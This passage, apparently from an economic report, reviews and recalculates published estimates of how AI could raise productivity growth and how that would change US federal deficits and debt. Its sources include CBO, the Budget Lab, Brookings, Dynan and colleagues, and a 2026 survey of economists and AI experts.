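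| And a larger saving on each | 19.9 | 100 | 64 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| And twice as many tasks affected | 40 | 100 | 64 | 14.5 | 1.4 |

No row requires AI that can do everything a person can. Cheaper and better models can raise all three inputs, so an estimate based on 2023's models goes out of date quickly.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the calculation with experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the leading models cut the time that people needed for a task by 8%. The study projects this trend forward and arrives at an average productivity effect of 175.1%. It keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% of tasks and assumes that automating all of them pays, because running the models costs so little compared with professional wages:

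0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.20

Productivity rises by about 20% over ten years (1.8% a year), which is 28 times Acemoglu's gain over the same period. Dropping the 23% multiplies the gain by about four, and the larger effect on each task multiplies it by about six and a half.

The second factor is too large if it is meant to be a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does the same task in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of 7.2%, as in the third row of the table. The published 20% would be right if the economy could use 2.75 times as much of what these workers produce without the value of each unit falling. That is plausible for some software but not for most audits or management reports. The study's stated limitations include holding the mix of tasks fixed and ignoring how prices and demand would respond.

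Other estimates fall between these two. Karger and colleagues review several:

- Aghion and Bunel (2024) put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks firms can profitably automate. They expect it to fade unless AI also produces new ideas.
- Researchers at the OECD (2024) estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. They allowed for industries that AI barely affects, which take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. In 2025 they estimated that labour productivity would grow 0.4 to 1.3 points faster in the countries most exposed to AI.
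- The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, has AI raising GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That is 0.15 points a year for the first ten years and about 0.05 points after that.

Two estimates from 2023 are still widely cited. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise yearly productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points. The consultancy McKinsey predicted an increase of 0.1 to 0.6 points from generative AI alone, or 0.5 to 3.4 points from generative AI and other technologies combined.

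All these calculations count only savings on tasks that people already do. They leave out the possibility that AI will create new products and new kinds of work, or speed up science. The formula also describes a one-off rise in the level of output, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have finished adopting the technology, and a lasting increase in growth would require a different mechanism.

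### Models in which AI does research or most work

Models of very fast growth add one or both of two assumptions. The first is that machines can do nearly all the work people do. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because each machine needs someone to use it. If machines can also replace the workers, the gains stop shrinking, and continued investment can keep raising output.

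The second assumption is that AI does research. Economists often describe research with an equation of this kind:

growth of productivity = θ × research effort × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of productivity, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a term like this to make AI's contribution shrink as productivity rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows over time.

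If AI does the research instead, society can buy more research as it gets richer. If it spends a constant share of output on AI research, and output rises in line with *A*, growth is proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup>. Each time productivity quadruples, growth doubles if β is 0.5 but halves if β is 1.5. So automated research alone does not guarantee that growth will keep accelerating. Combining it with machines that replace workers makes acceleration more likely, because output then grows through investment as well as through new ideas.

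Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models with both kinds of automation, and in some of them growth accelerates without limit. Korinek (2024) models an economy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any job better than most workers, and finds that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Davidson (2021) discusses growth of around 30% a year, which would double output about every two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give growth that fast about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, and they list regulation and physical limits among the reasons it might not happen.

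The main objection is that production needs many tasks at once, so the ones AI can't do hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this argument through three papers. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that growth is still limited by whatever is hard to improve, even if AI can replace people in generating ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the automation of both goods and ideas production, but tasks in their model are poor substitutes for each other, so human labour, which improves slowly, still limits growth. Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

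A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast, and people move to the tasks that remain. Then:

new output / old output = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*m*)

If AI does half of all work ten times as fast, output rises by 82%. Even if it does that half instantly and for free, output only doubles. Spread over twenty years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far below 30%. Growth of 30% a year for twenty years multiplies output by 190, so AI would have to take over at least 99.5% of present work. For growth of 18% a year, it would have to take over at least about 96%.

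The same arithmetic applies inside a laboratory. If half of a researcher's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, even an AI that did the thinking instantly would only double the pace of research.

Assuming fixed proportions makes the bottleneck as severe as possible. In practice, people can often weaken it by replacing something expensive with something cheaper, such as a clinic visit with a video call. Supporters of the fast-growth models also reply that AGI combined with capable robots could, by definition, do nearly all tasks. The disagreement is then about the last few per cent of work, including jobs that the law or customers reserve for people. Past automation offers little evidence about that, because it never came close to covering all work.

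### Surveys of economists and AI experts

*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, May 2026) reported that economists surveyed had a median forecast of 2.5% a year for US labour productivity growth from 2025 to 2030. The number came from a Yale Budget Lab study of AI and federal debt, and it matches one result in Karger and colleagues' survey. But that result assumed moderate AI progress. When the economists weren't asked to assume a particular rate of progress, their median forecast was 2.0%, barely above the recent rate of 1.94%.

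Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave forecasts for the five years to 2030 and to 2050, first overall and then for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
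- With moderate progress, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios did not cover how quickly businesses would adopt AI. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

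| Economists' median forecast of labour productivity growth (% a year) | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to 2030 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Five years to 2050 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Weighting the three scenario forecasts for 2030 by their probabilities gives about 2.4%, which is higher than the economists' overall forecast of 2.0%. Medians don't have to average out exactly, but the gap suggests that the overall forecast stayed closer to the historical trend than the economists' own views on AI implied. The press figure of 2.5% misstates their answer, though it is close to the weighted average.

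The four groups mostly agreed about near-term GDP growth but diverged over long-term growth if AI progresses rapidly. The table shows median forecasts, in per cent a year.

| GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
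| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Individual respondents were far less certain than the medians suggest. For 2045 to 2049 with rapid progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1.0% to 7.0% and the typical AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. Each saw a one-in-ten chance of an outcome below their range and a one-in-ten chance of one above it.

The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished a survey that took eight hours on average, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which made little difference to the results, but they could not correct for other differences between people who accept such an invitation and those who don't.

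The economists attributed their modest forecasts mainly to slow adoption, citing electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected generative AI to assist only 24% of working hours by 2030, but 62% by 2050.

The economists' forecasts for rapid progress still look low. They imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the overall forecast. In the fixed-proportions formula, AI could produce that gain by taking over only a fifth of present work, or about a quarter after allowing for the smaller labour force they also predict. Yet the scenario describes AI that beats people at most tasks by 2030. Very slow adoption could reconcile that with the forecast gain.

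Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ so much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the differences largely to expectations about the technology, since AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The economist Tom Cunningham made a similar argument in 2025. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the difference between rapid and slower progress scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the total variance in experts' GDP forecasts for 2030. Disagreement among experts about growth within the same scenario accounted for another 16%, and each expert's own uncertainty within a scenario accounted for the remaining 79%.

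The 5% follows almost directly from the forecasts. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds one point to growth, it contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to a total variance of about 2.2. Someone who expected it to add 20 points would get a contribution of 48. The result therefore reflects these experts' doubt that even very capable AI would transform growth, and it can't show whether they are right. The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts any disagreement over which of those two is more likely as disagreement about economics.

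The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters also collects productivity forecasts. In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, Kishor argues that these forecasts are probably too low if AI delivers even half of what its proponents expect, but will look prescient if it doesn't. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far.

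### The estimates in one unit

The last table converts the estimates into the percentage points AI would add to yearly output growth if hours worked didn't change. It multiplies gains in total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.5 to allow for extra investment. For the survey, it subtracts the slow-progress forecast from the others. Where the survey results above give no slow-progress figure, it subtracts the overall forecast instead. For the fast-growth models, it subtracts ordinary growth of 2% to 3%. A dash marks an estimate with no range.

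| Estimate | Date | Horizon | As published | Points added to yearly growth | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2026 | 2026–2036 | 1% more output by 2036 | 0.1 | Could be higher or lower; no range for AI |
| OBR, for Britain | 2025 | Fifth year | 0.2 points | 0.2 | – |
| White House | 2026 | To 2036 | 3.0% total growth | Not stated; about 1.3 if all else matched CBO | – |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points of TFP | 0.1 | 0.05 points of TFP if later tasks are harder |
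| Penn Wharton | 2025 | To 2035 | 1.5% more GDP | 0.15 | – |
| OECD | 2024 | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP | 0.4–0.9 | Range as shown |
| OECD, most exposed countries | 2025 | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | Range as shown |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Ten years | 0.5–1.3 points of TFP | 0.8–2.0 | Range as shown |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | 2023 | To 2040 | 0.1–0.6 points | 0.1–0.6 | Range as shown |
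| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Ten years | 1.5 points | 1.5 | – |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2025 | Ten years | 20% more productivity | 2.8, or 1.0 with a 64% cost saving | – |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, moderate progress | 2026 | 2025–2029 | 2.5% labour productivity growth | 0.5 | – |
| Same, rapid progress | 2026 | 2025–2029 | 3.2% labour productivity growth | 1.2 | Total GDP growth of 1.2% to 5.5% |
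| Same survey, AI experts, rapid progress | 2026 | 2045–2049 | 5.3% GDP growth | 2.3 | Total GDP growth of 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Korinek | 2024 | After AGI | Over 18% productivity growth | Over 15 | Depends on AGI arriving |
| Davidson | 2021 | By 2100 | About 30% growth | About 27 | Discussed as a possibility |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2024 | By 2100 | Explosive growth | No single rate | About 50%, if AI can broadly replace labour |

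## Forecasts of AI's effect on public finances

Faster growth from AI would lower the debt ratio by raising GDP and tax revenue, but it could also raise interest rates and public spending. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025) gives a first idea of the net effect. In its baseline, debt rises from 100% of GDP in 2025 to 156% in 2055. If productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than CBO projects, debt reaches only 113%, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone, and the result would be the same whatever the cause.

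If the relation were linear, each extra tenth of a point of productivity growth would lower debt in 2055 by 43/5 = 8.6% of GDP. CBO raised its debt projection for 2055 by 16 points within a year, and offsetting that revision would take nearly two tenths of a point of extra productivity growth sustained for three decades.

Slower growth adds more to debt than faster growth removes, because interest compounds, so the relation is not quite linear. The 2023 edition of *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projected debt in 2053 at 181% of GDP in the baseline, 137% (44 points lower) with productivity growth half a point faster, and 228% (47 points higher) with productivity growth half a point slower. For changes of up to half a point, 8.6 points of debt per tenth of a point of growth is a fair approximation, but it is less reliable for larger changes. Brookings warns that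 debt could become explosive as the interest rate on it rises further above the growth rate.

Timing matters more than this asymmetry. Extra growth in 2027 makes the economy larger in every later year, while extra growth in 2054 has little time to affect the debt. If each year's budget improves in proportion to the gain in output, ten years of faster growth at the start of a thirty-year period deliver about 56% of the budget gain from thirty such years, and ten years at the end deliver about 11%. CBO has published a figure for AI's contribution to growth only for the first decade, at 0.1 percentage points a year. If AI adds nothing afterwards, this rough calculation implies that debt in 2055 would be lower by about 5% of GDP.

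### How faster growth lowers the debt ratio

Most of the improvement in CBO's result has to come from smaller primary deficits, and little of it comes from the economy outgrowing its debt. How fast an economy outgrows its debt depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. CBO assumes that interest rates on new borrowing change by about as much as productivity growth, so the gap barely changes when growth speeds up. In its 2024 analysis, for example, productivity growth half a point slower came with interest rates half a point lower, according to American Action Forum, a think tank.

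Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, break the improvement into parts. They assume that AI raises total factor productivity growth in businesses outside farming from the 1.1% a year in CBO's baseline to 1.6%. Extra investment follows, and GDP is about 5% higher than in the baseline after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty. Debt in 2056 is then 136% of GDP instead of 175%. The 39-point reduction consists of:

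- 30 points from spending other than interest, which grows more slowly than GDP
- 7 points from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt
- 2 points from revenue, which grows slightly faster than GDP as rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets.

These figures don't independently confirm CBO's, because Dynan and colleagues applied the percentage changes from CBO's 2025 analysis to its 2026 baseline.

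Spending dominates, even though faster growth does not cut any programme, because when revenue rises in line with GDP, the deficit shrinks as a share of GDP only if spending grows more slowly. For example, a country with GDP of 100, revenue of 17 and spending of 23 has a deficit of 6% of GDP. If output turns out 10% higher, revenue rises with it to 18.7. If spending stays at 23, the deficit falls to 4.3, or 3.9% of the larger GDP. If spending also rises by 10%, to 25.3, the deficit is still 6% of GDP.

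Some of the lag in the US projections comes from Social Security law. A new retiree's benefit is based on past wages, but afterwards it rises only with prices. If productivity and wages grow half a percentage point a year faster, someone who retired twenty years ago receives about 10% less relative to current wages than they otherwise would.

The rest of the lag comes largely from CBO's methods. In its alternative scenarios, CBO leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years even though the economy is larger. It also assumes that faster growth has no effect on discretionary spending, which shrinks from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.0% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues find that implausible and let discretionary spending grow in line with GDP after the first decade and a transition period, but it still falls to 4.5% of GDP.

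If legislators instead kept all non-interest spending growing in step with the larger economy, the 30 points would disappear. Debt would reach about 166% of GDP in 2056, only 9 points below the baseline.

The interest rate assumption matters less but is not trivial. If AI did not raise interest rates at all, debt in 2056 would be a further 12 points lower. Dynan and colleagues think this is possible if faster growth attracts foreign capital, but note that heavy investment in computing and energy could push rates up. In CBO's 2023 analysis, debt reached 231% of GDP instead of 181% if the gap between the average interest rate on it and the baseline grew by 0.05 points a year, to about 1.5 points after thirty years. An investment boom that raised rates by that much without raising productivity would more than cancel the benefit of half a point of extra growth.

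### Who receives the extra income

The federal government taxes different kinds of income at different rates, so the revenue from AI depends on who earns the gains. Dynan and colleagues explore this in four scenarios. The last row of the table is a variant of the fourth scenario.

| AI's effect on yearly productivity growth | Share of workers who lose their jobs | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP; baseline 175) |
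|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| +0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 126 |
| +0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 126 |
| +1.0 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from capital only | 126 |
| +1.0 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 81 |

Greater inequality lowers the debt in this model. Households as a whole pay 20.6% of their income in federal taxes, while the richest fifth pay 25.9%, so the same extra income yields more revenue when it goes to the richest fifth.

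Moving the gains from work to capital has the opposite effect, and is large enough to cancel the benefit of half a point of yearly growth. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income. They start from CBO's estimates that the normal return on new investment is taxed at about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings, and use 10% as a rough average. For profits above a normal return and income from existing assets, they calculate a rate of 28%. They assume that half the extra capital income falls into each group, which gives 19%, and subtract 4 points for tax evasion.

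After thirty years, GDP in this scenario is 35% higher. Taxing the extra income at 15% instead of 25.9% reduces annual revenue by 0.35 × 10.9 = 3.8% of the original GDP, or 2.8% of the larger one. The annual losses grow to this size over the three decades and add up to the 45-point difference between the last two rows. The 15% rate is based on a chain of rough guesses, though, and changing it by a few points would change the result by many points of GDP.

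The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research group, reached a similar conclusion in July for a much shorter horizon, using a model that covers only revenue. With rapid AI progress, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, higher than in CBO's baseline, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* reports that the scenario assumes GDP growth of 3.3% a year, the same as the economists' median forecast for rapid progress in Karger and colleagues' survey. With slow AI progress, revenue would hardly change.

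Axios explains the shortfall by comparing top tax rates of 37% on wages, 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. The comparison is incomplete because the same profit can be taxed at both of the last two rates. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and if its owner later pays 23.8% on the remaining $79, the government collects $39.80 in total. Capital income yields less tax mainly because owners can postpone selling their shares, pass them to heirs or hold them through pension accounts and charities, and because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment quickly.

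A stock market boom can raise revenue temporarily. Federal revenue rose by 2.2% of GDP in the 1990s, with capital gains taxes the biggest contributor, according to earlier Brookings research described in Bove (2026), *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. That increase disappeared within a decade. A model that applies one average tax rate to capital income would miss both the rise and the fall.

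ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, doubts that the tax base will shift much. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of change. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years that share has declined by only about 0.1% a year. But the Budget Lab finds that revenue would still rise, though by about half as much as it would with stable income shares. A much smaller and slower shift can produce that result.

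### Job losses and support for workers

The Budget Lab's earlier analysis, from May, also includes the cost of lost jobs. It assumes labour productivity growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. The table shows its results for 2035, as reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

| Budget Lab scenario | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
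| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Faster productivity growth, full employment | 100.3 |
| Faster growth, fewer people in the labour force, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | about 108 |
| Same, with $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |

The lower payment is about equal to current unemployment benefits, and the higher one equals the average retirement benefit. With the higher payment, job losses and support payments offset about two-thirds of the improvement.

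Lost work seems to add more to the debt than support payments do. Raising support by $36,500 a person adds about 4 points to the debt, so at the same rate the first $5,500 would add about 0.6. The other 7 points of the gap between full employment and the $5,500 scenario must come mostly from fewer people working, which reduces output and tax revenue.

Dynan and colleagues get a very different result for job losses. In their table of scenarios, adding a loss of 2% of jobs leaves debt at 126% of GDP. They assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output by working longer or becoming more skilled, and that Congress creates no new benefits. They also leave out the extra spending on existing benefits for poorer people. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work did reduce output.

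The assumption of no new benefits isolates the effect of current policy, but it is unlikely to hold. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Many people whose occupation is shrinking would need longer to retrain. Dynan and colleagues review studies in which laid-off workers earned less for years and had worse health, and expect such losses to create strong pressure for more generous support.

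The size of the initial gain in the May analysis is also uncertain. Axios reports that faster growth with full employment would lower the 2035 deficit from 6.2% to 3.7% of GDP, a gain of 2.5 points. Third Way, a centrist think tank, puts the Budget Lab's improvement at 1.6 points, or 0.8 after accounting for job losses and support for workers. The two figures may refer to different years or averages. A rough calculation comes closer to Third Way's figure. Ten years of growth at 2.5% instead of 1.8% would make output about 7% larger. If spending stayed the same in dollars, that would cut the deficit by about 1.5 points before any saving on interest.

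### Health care, longer lives and defence

The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) includes effects that the other models leave out. It simulates a broad productivity gain, one that disrupts the labour market, one concentrated in health care, and a combination of all three. It finds that a "once-in-a-generation" gain could reduce the annual deficit from roughly 6% to 2% of GDP by 2036.

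Press reports describe the improvement as $2.2 trillion, which is a reduction in one year's deficit, not a ten-year total. CBO's baseline projects a 2036 deficit of $3.1 trillion, or 6.7% of GDP, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). That implies GDP of about $46 trillion, so $2.2 trillion is nearly 5% of GDP. Harris and colleagues' summary also gives the gain as about 5 percentage points, presumably measured from the projected 6.7% rather than today's 6%.

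They then identify five effects of AI that could take back more than half of this:

- Better medical care could lengthen lives and add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- About 6 million fewer people could be working, which would also increase spending on food aid and disability benefits.
- Income could move from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- Higher interest rates could add around $60 billion to the cost of the debt in 2036.
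- An international arms race in AI could add over $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The deficit would then be above 4% of GDP in 2036. That is smaller than in the baseline, but debt would probably still be growing faster than the economy if interest rates also rose.

The five offsets differ greatly in size. Together they cancel half of the gain, or $1.1 trillion a year. Interest makes up $60 billion of that and defence an average of $35 billion. If each of the 3 million additional older people received the $42,000 that the Budget Lab uses for retirement benefits, they would cost about $126 billion. These three effects total roughly $220 billion, so even with some allowance for inflation, most of the offset must come from fewer people working and lower taxes on capital. Those are the two effects that the Budget Lab studied, and economists know little about how large either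 would be.

*Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presents a model in which raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.7% increases the 2035 deficit from 7.2% to 7.9% of GDP. The main cause is health care spending, though higher interest rates also contribute. The model assumes that productivity in health care does not improve, so as wages rise elsewhere, hospitals must pay more to keep their staff. People with higher incomes also want more care. As a result, health spending reaches 21.7% of GDP instead of 21.0%. The real interest rate on government debt reaches 3.04% instead of 2.53%.

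These two changes explain the larger deficit only if faster growth helps the rest of the budget very little. The government pays for about half of health care, so the extra health spending costs it about 0.35% of GDP. An interest rate half a point higher, on debt as large as GDP, costs it about another 0.5% of GDP. Together these slightly exceed the 0.7-point increase in the deficit, so the rest of the budget improves by less than 0.2 points. Yet income per person is about 8% higher in the faster-growth case. In the earlier example with spending fixed at 23, an 8% gain in output would lower the deficit by about 1.7 points. In the model, most other spending must therefore grow nearly as fast as the economy.

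### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from different growth assumptions. Harris and colleagues found that GDP growth had by far the largest effect on their results. At the low end, Third Way cites estimates in which AI raises GDP by 1.9% by 2035 and cuts that year's deficit by only 0.3% of GDP. But growth can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Washington Examiner's model and the Budget Lab's assume similar growth, yet one shows a larger deficit and the other a much smaller one.

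Health care is one source of the gap. CBO's scenarios assume that faster growth doesn't change Medicare spending in dollars for the first ten years. The Washington Examiner's model assumes that health spending grows faster than GDP. Harris and colleagues allow for AI cutting administrative costs, which make up a quarter of health programmes' expenses, but also for longer lives pushing spending back up. None of the three assumptions is obviously wrong. AI could cut paperwork quickly without much reducing the number of nurses a hospital needs.

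The more important difference is whether the rest of the budget keeps pace with incomes. CBO's method mostly holds spending to current law and fixed rules, so growth reduces spending as a share of GDP. It is misleading to read the result as a forecast of AI's effect on the debt, because most of the gain depends on Congress letting the share of national income that goes to pensioners, schools and the armed forces shrink for thirty years.

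History gives little reason to expect that. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the large health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades. Defence spending has shown none for three decades. Americans' median income has risen by more than 50% after inflation in half a century, yet voters are no keener on higher taxes or lower benefits. After CBO projected large surpluses in 2001, Congress soon cut taxes and raised spending.

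CBO projected in 2023 that federal debt would reach 181% of GDP in 2053. If discretionary spending and revenue instead stayed at their 30-year average shares of GDP, debt would exceed 250%. That change in policy would add at least 69 percentage points to the debt, well over the 44 points that raising productivity growth by half a percentage point would remove.

Estimates for other countries are scarcer and less detailed. Filiz Unsal, a senior economist at the OECD, said that an AI productivity surge could lower debt across OECD countries by 10 percentage points of GDP in 2036, according to The Financial Express. The OECD otherwise expects debt to rise from 110% of GDP to about 150%, so AI would prevent about a quarter of the increase. Her estimate applies only if AI increases employment, whereas the Budget Lab and Harris and colleagues assume in their less favourable scenarios that AI reduces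 it.

Nearly all these results are conditional calculations. CBO says even its baseline projections are "not predictions of budgetary outcomes", and the Budget Lab feeds survey answers into a simple model without endorsing them. Dynan and colleagues decline to give probabilities because they consider assigning them "exceedingly difficult". Unsal's figure is an official's estimate for one favourable case. Averaging the results therefore wouldn't give the expected effect of AI on the debt, and the highest and lowest can't be treated as the ends of a likely range. Of these figures, only CBO's small allowance for AI in its baseline is part of an official agency's central estimate of the economy.

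Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of their work, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner suggest that the government start small now, for example with limited wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The government could also begin buying modest amounts of company shares, so that the public would receive part of the gains from AI if they go mainly to capital. Congress could expand either programme later if workers' losses or company profits turned out to be large.

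## Whether the past record applies to AI forecasts, and what early results show

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth and debt start from the same equations as ordinary official projections, so they are unlikely to be more accurate than those projections have been. Forecasters usually raise the assumed level of total factor productivity to account for AI and keep the rest of the baseline, including any mistakes about immigration or retirement.

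Errors in interest rate forecasts also affect debt forecasts. From 1984 to 2018, CBO's five-year forecasts of the ten-year Treasury rate had a root mean square error of 1.2 percentage points. In 2023 the agency calculated that interest rates 0.1 points higher for five years would add $107 billion to deficits over that period. If the cost rises in proportion, rates 1.2 points above the forecast, a typical error, would add about $1.3 trillion.

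AI forecasts also add errors of their own. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Acemoglu used the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, but their results were very different because they chose different inputs. The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the share of tasks affected, the share of those worth automating and the saving on each could each easily be wrong by a factor of two. If those errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. With an estimate of 0.5 percentage points a year, the true figure could then easily be as low as 0.15 or as high as 1.7.

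ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) argues that AI will resemble earlier technologies. It says growth comes in long waves as technologies such as electricity and semiconductors emerge, spread and are exhausted, and it predicts that AI's effects over the next decade will be modest. If that is right, the record of past projections is a good guide to how accurate AI forecasts will be, because computers were one of those waves and forecasters missed both the start and the end of their effect on productivity. But there have been only a handful of such waves, too few to show how large the next one will be.

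### Reasons the record may not apply

CBO's error statistics cover forecasts made since 1976. In that period, the trend of productivity growth changed three times, each time by roughly one and a half percentage points. The statistics include no larger change, so error ranges based on them would be too narrow if AI raised annual productivity growth by several points.

The scale of investment is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that AI investment in the United States will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest US technology firms, which spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, would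 risk bankruptcy unless their profits grew to match. In their model, spending on this scale implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7.

This inference depends on the firms' expectations being accurate, and investors can be wrong about a new technology. A boom in one sector also has a limited direct effect on the whole economy. If the AI sector made up 3% of output, multiplying its productivity by 2.7 would raise total output by only about 5%, unless the sector grew or made other industries more productive.

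Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a different reason for doubting the old equations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (2025), she argues that AI is already changing the relationship between growth and employment, and that its demand for capital crowds out investment elsewhere. Budget forecasts are especially exposed to such a change because the government taxes wages and profits differently, so a forecaster could predict GDP correctly and still misjudge revenue if the split between wages and profits shifted.

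These arguments are good reasons to widen forecast ranges, but much weaker reasons to raise the central forecast, because an unfamiliar technology could also have smaller effects than expected. The errors in past projections are best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty in AI forecasts.

Another objection is that it is unfair to score a scenario as if it were a forecast. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, which compares White House projections with outcomes, warns that a gap between them doesn't necessarily reflect on the quality of the projections, because laws and economic conditions change. The same defence applies to most calculations of AI's effect on debt. It is a fair defence of a scenario's overall result, but parts of the scenario can still be tested. If productivity grows as fast as assumed but revenue doesn't rise as projected, the revenue model was wrong. A set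 of scenarios with probabilities attached can also be scored as a whole.

### AI's effect beside ordinary forecast error

CBO's forecasts of average growth over five years have a root mean square error of 1.2 percentage points. For forecasts made from 1979 to 2018, the average absolute error was 0.8 points and the average error was +0.2 points. The next table shows what would happen if CBO left AI out of a five-year forecast and AI then raised growth, assuming that CBO's other errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

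| AI's addition to yearly growth (points) | Extra output after five years (%) | Chance of beating the forecast by at least this much without AI (%) | Chance that growth ends above CBO's two-thirds range if AI adds this (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 47 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 34 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 75 |

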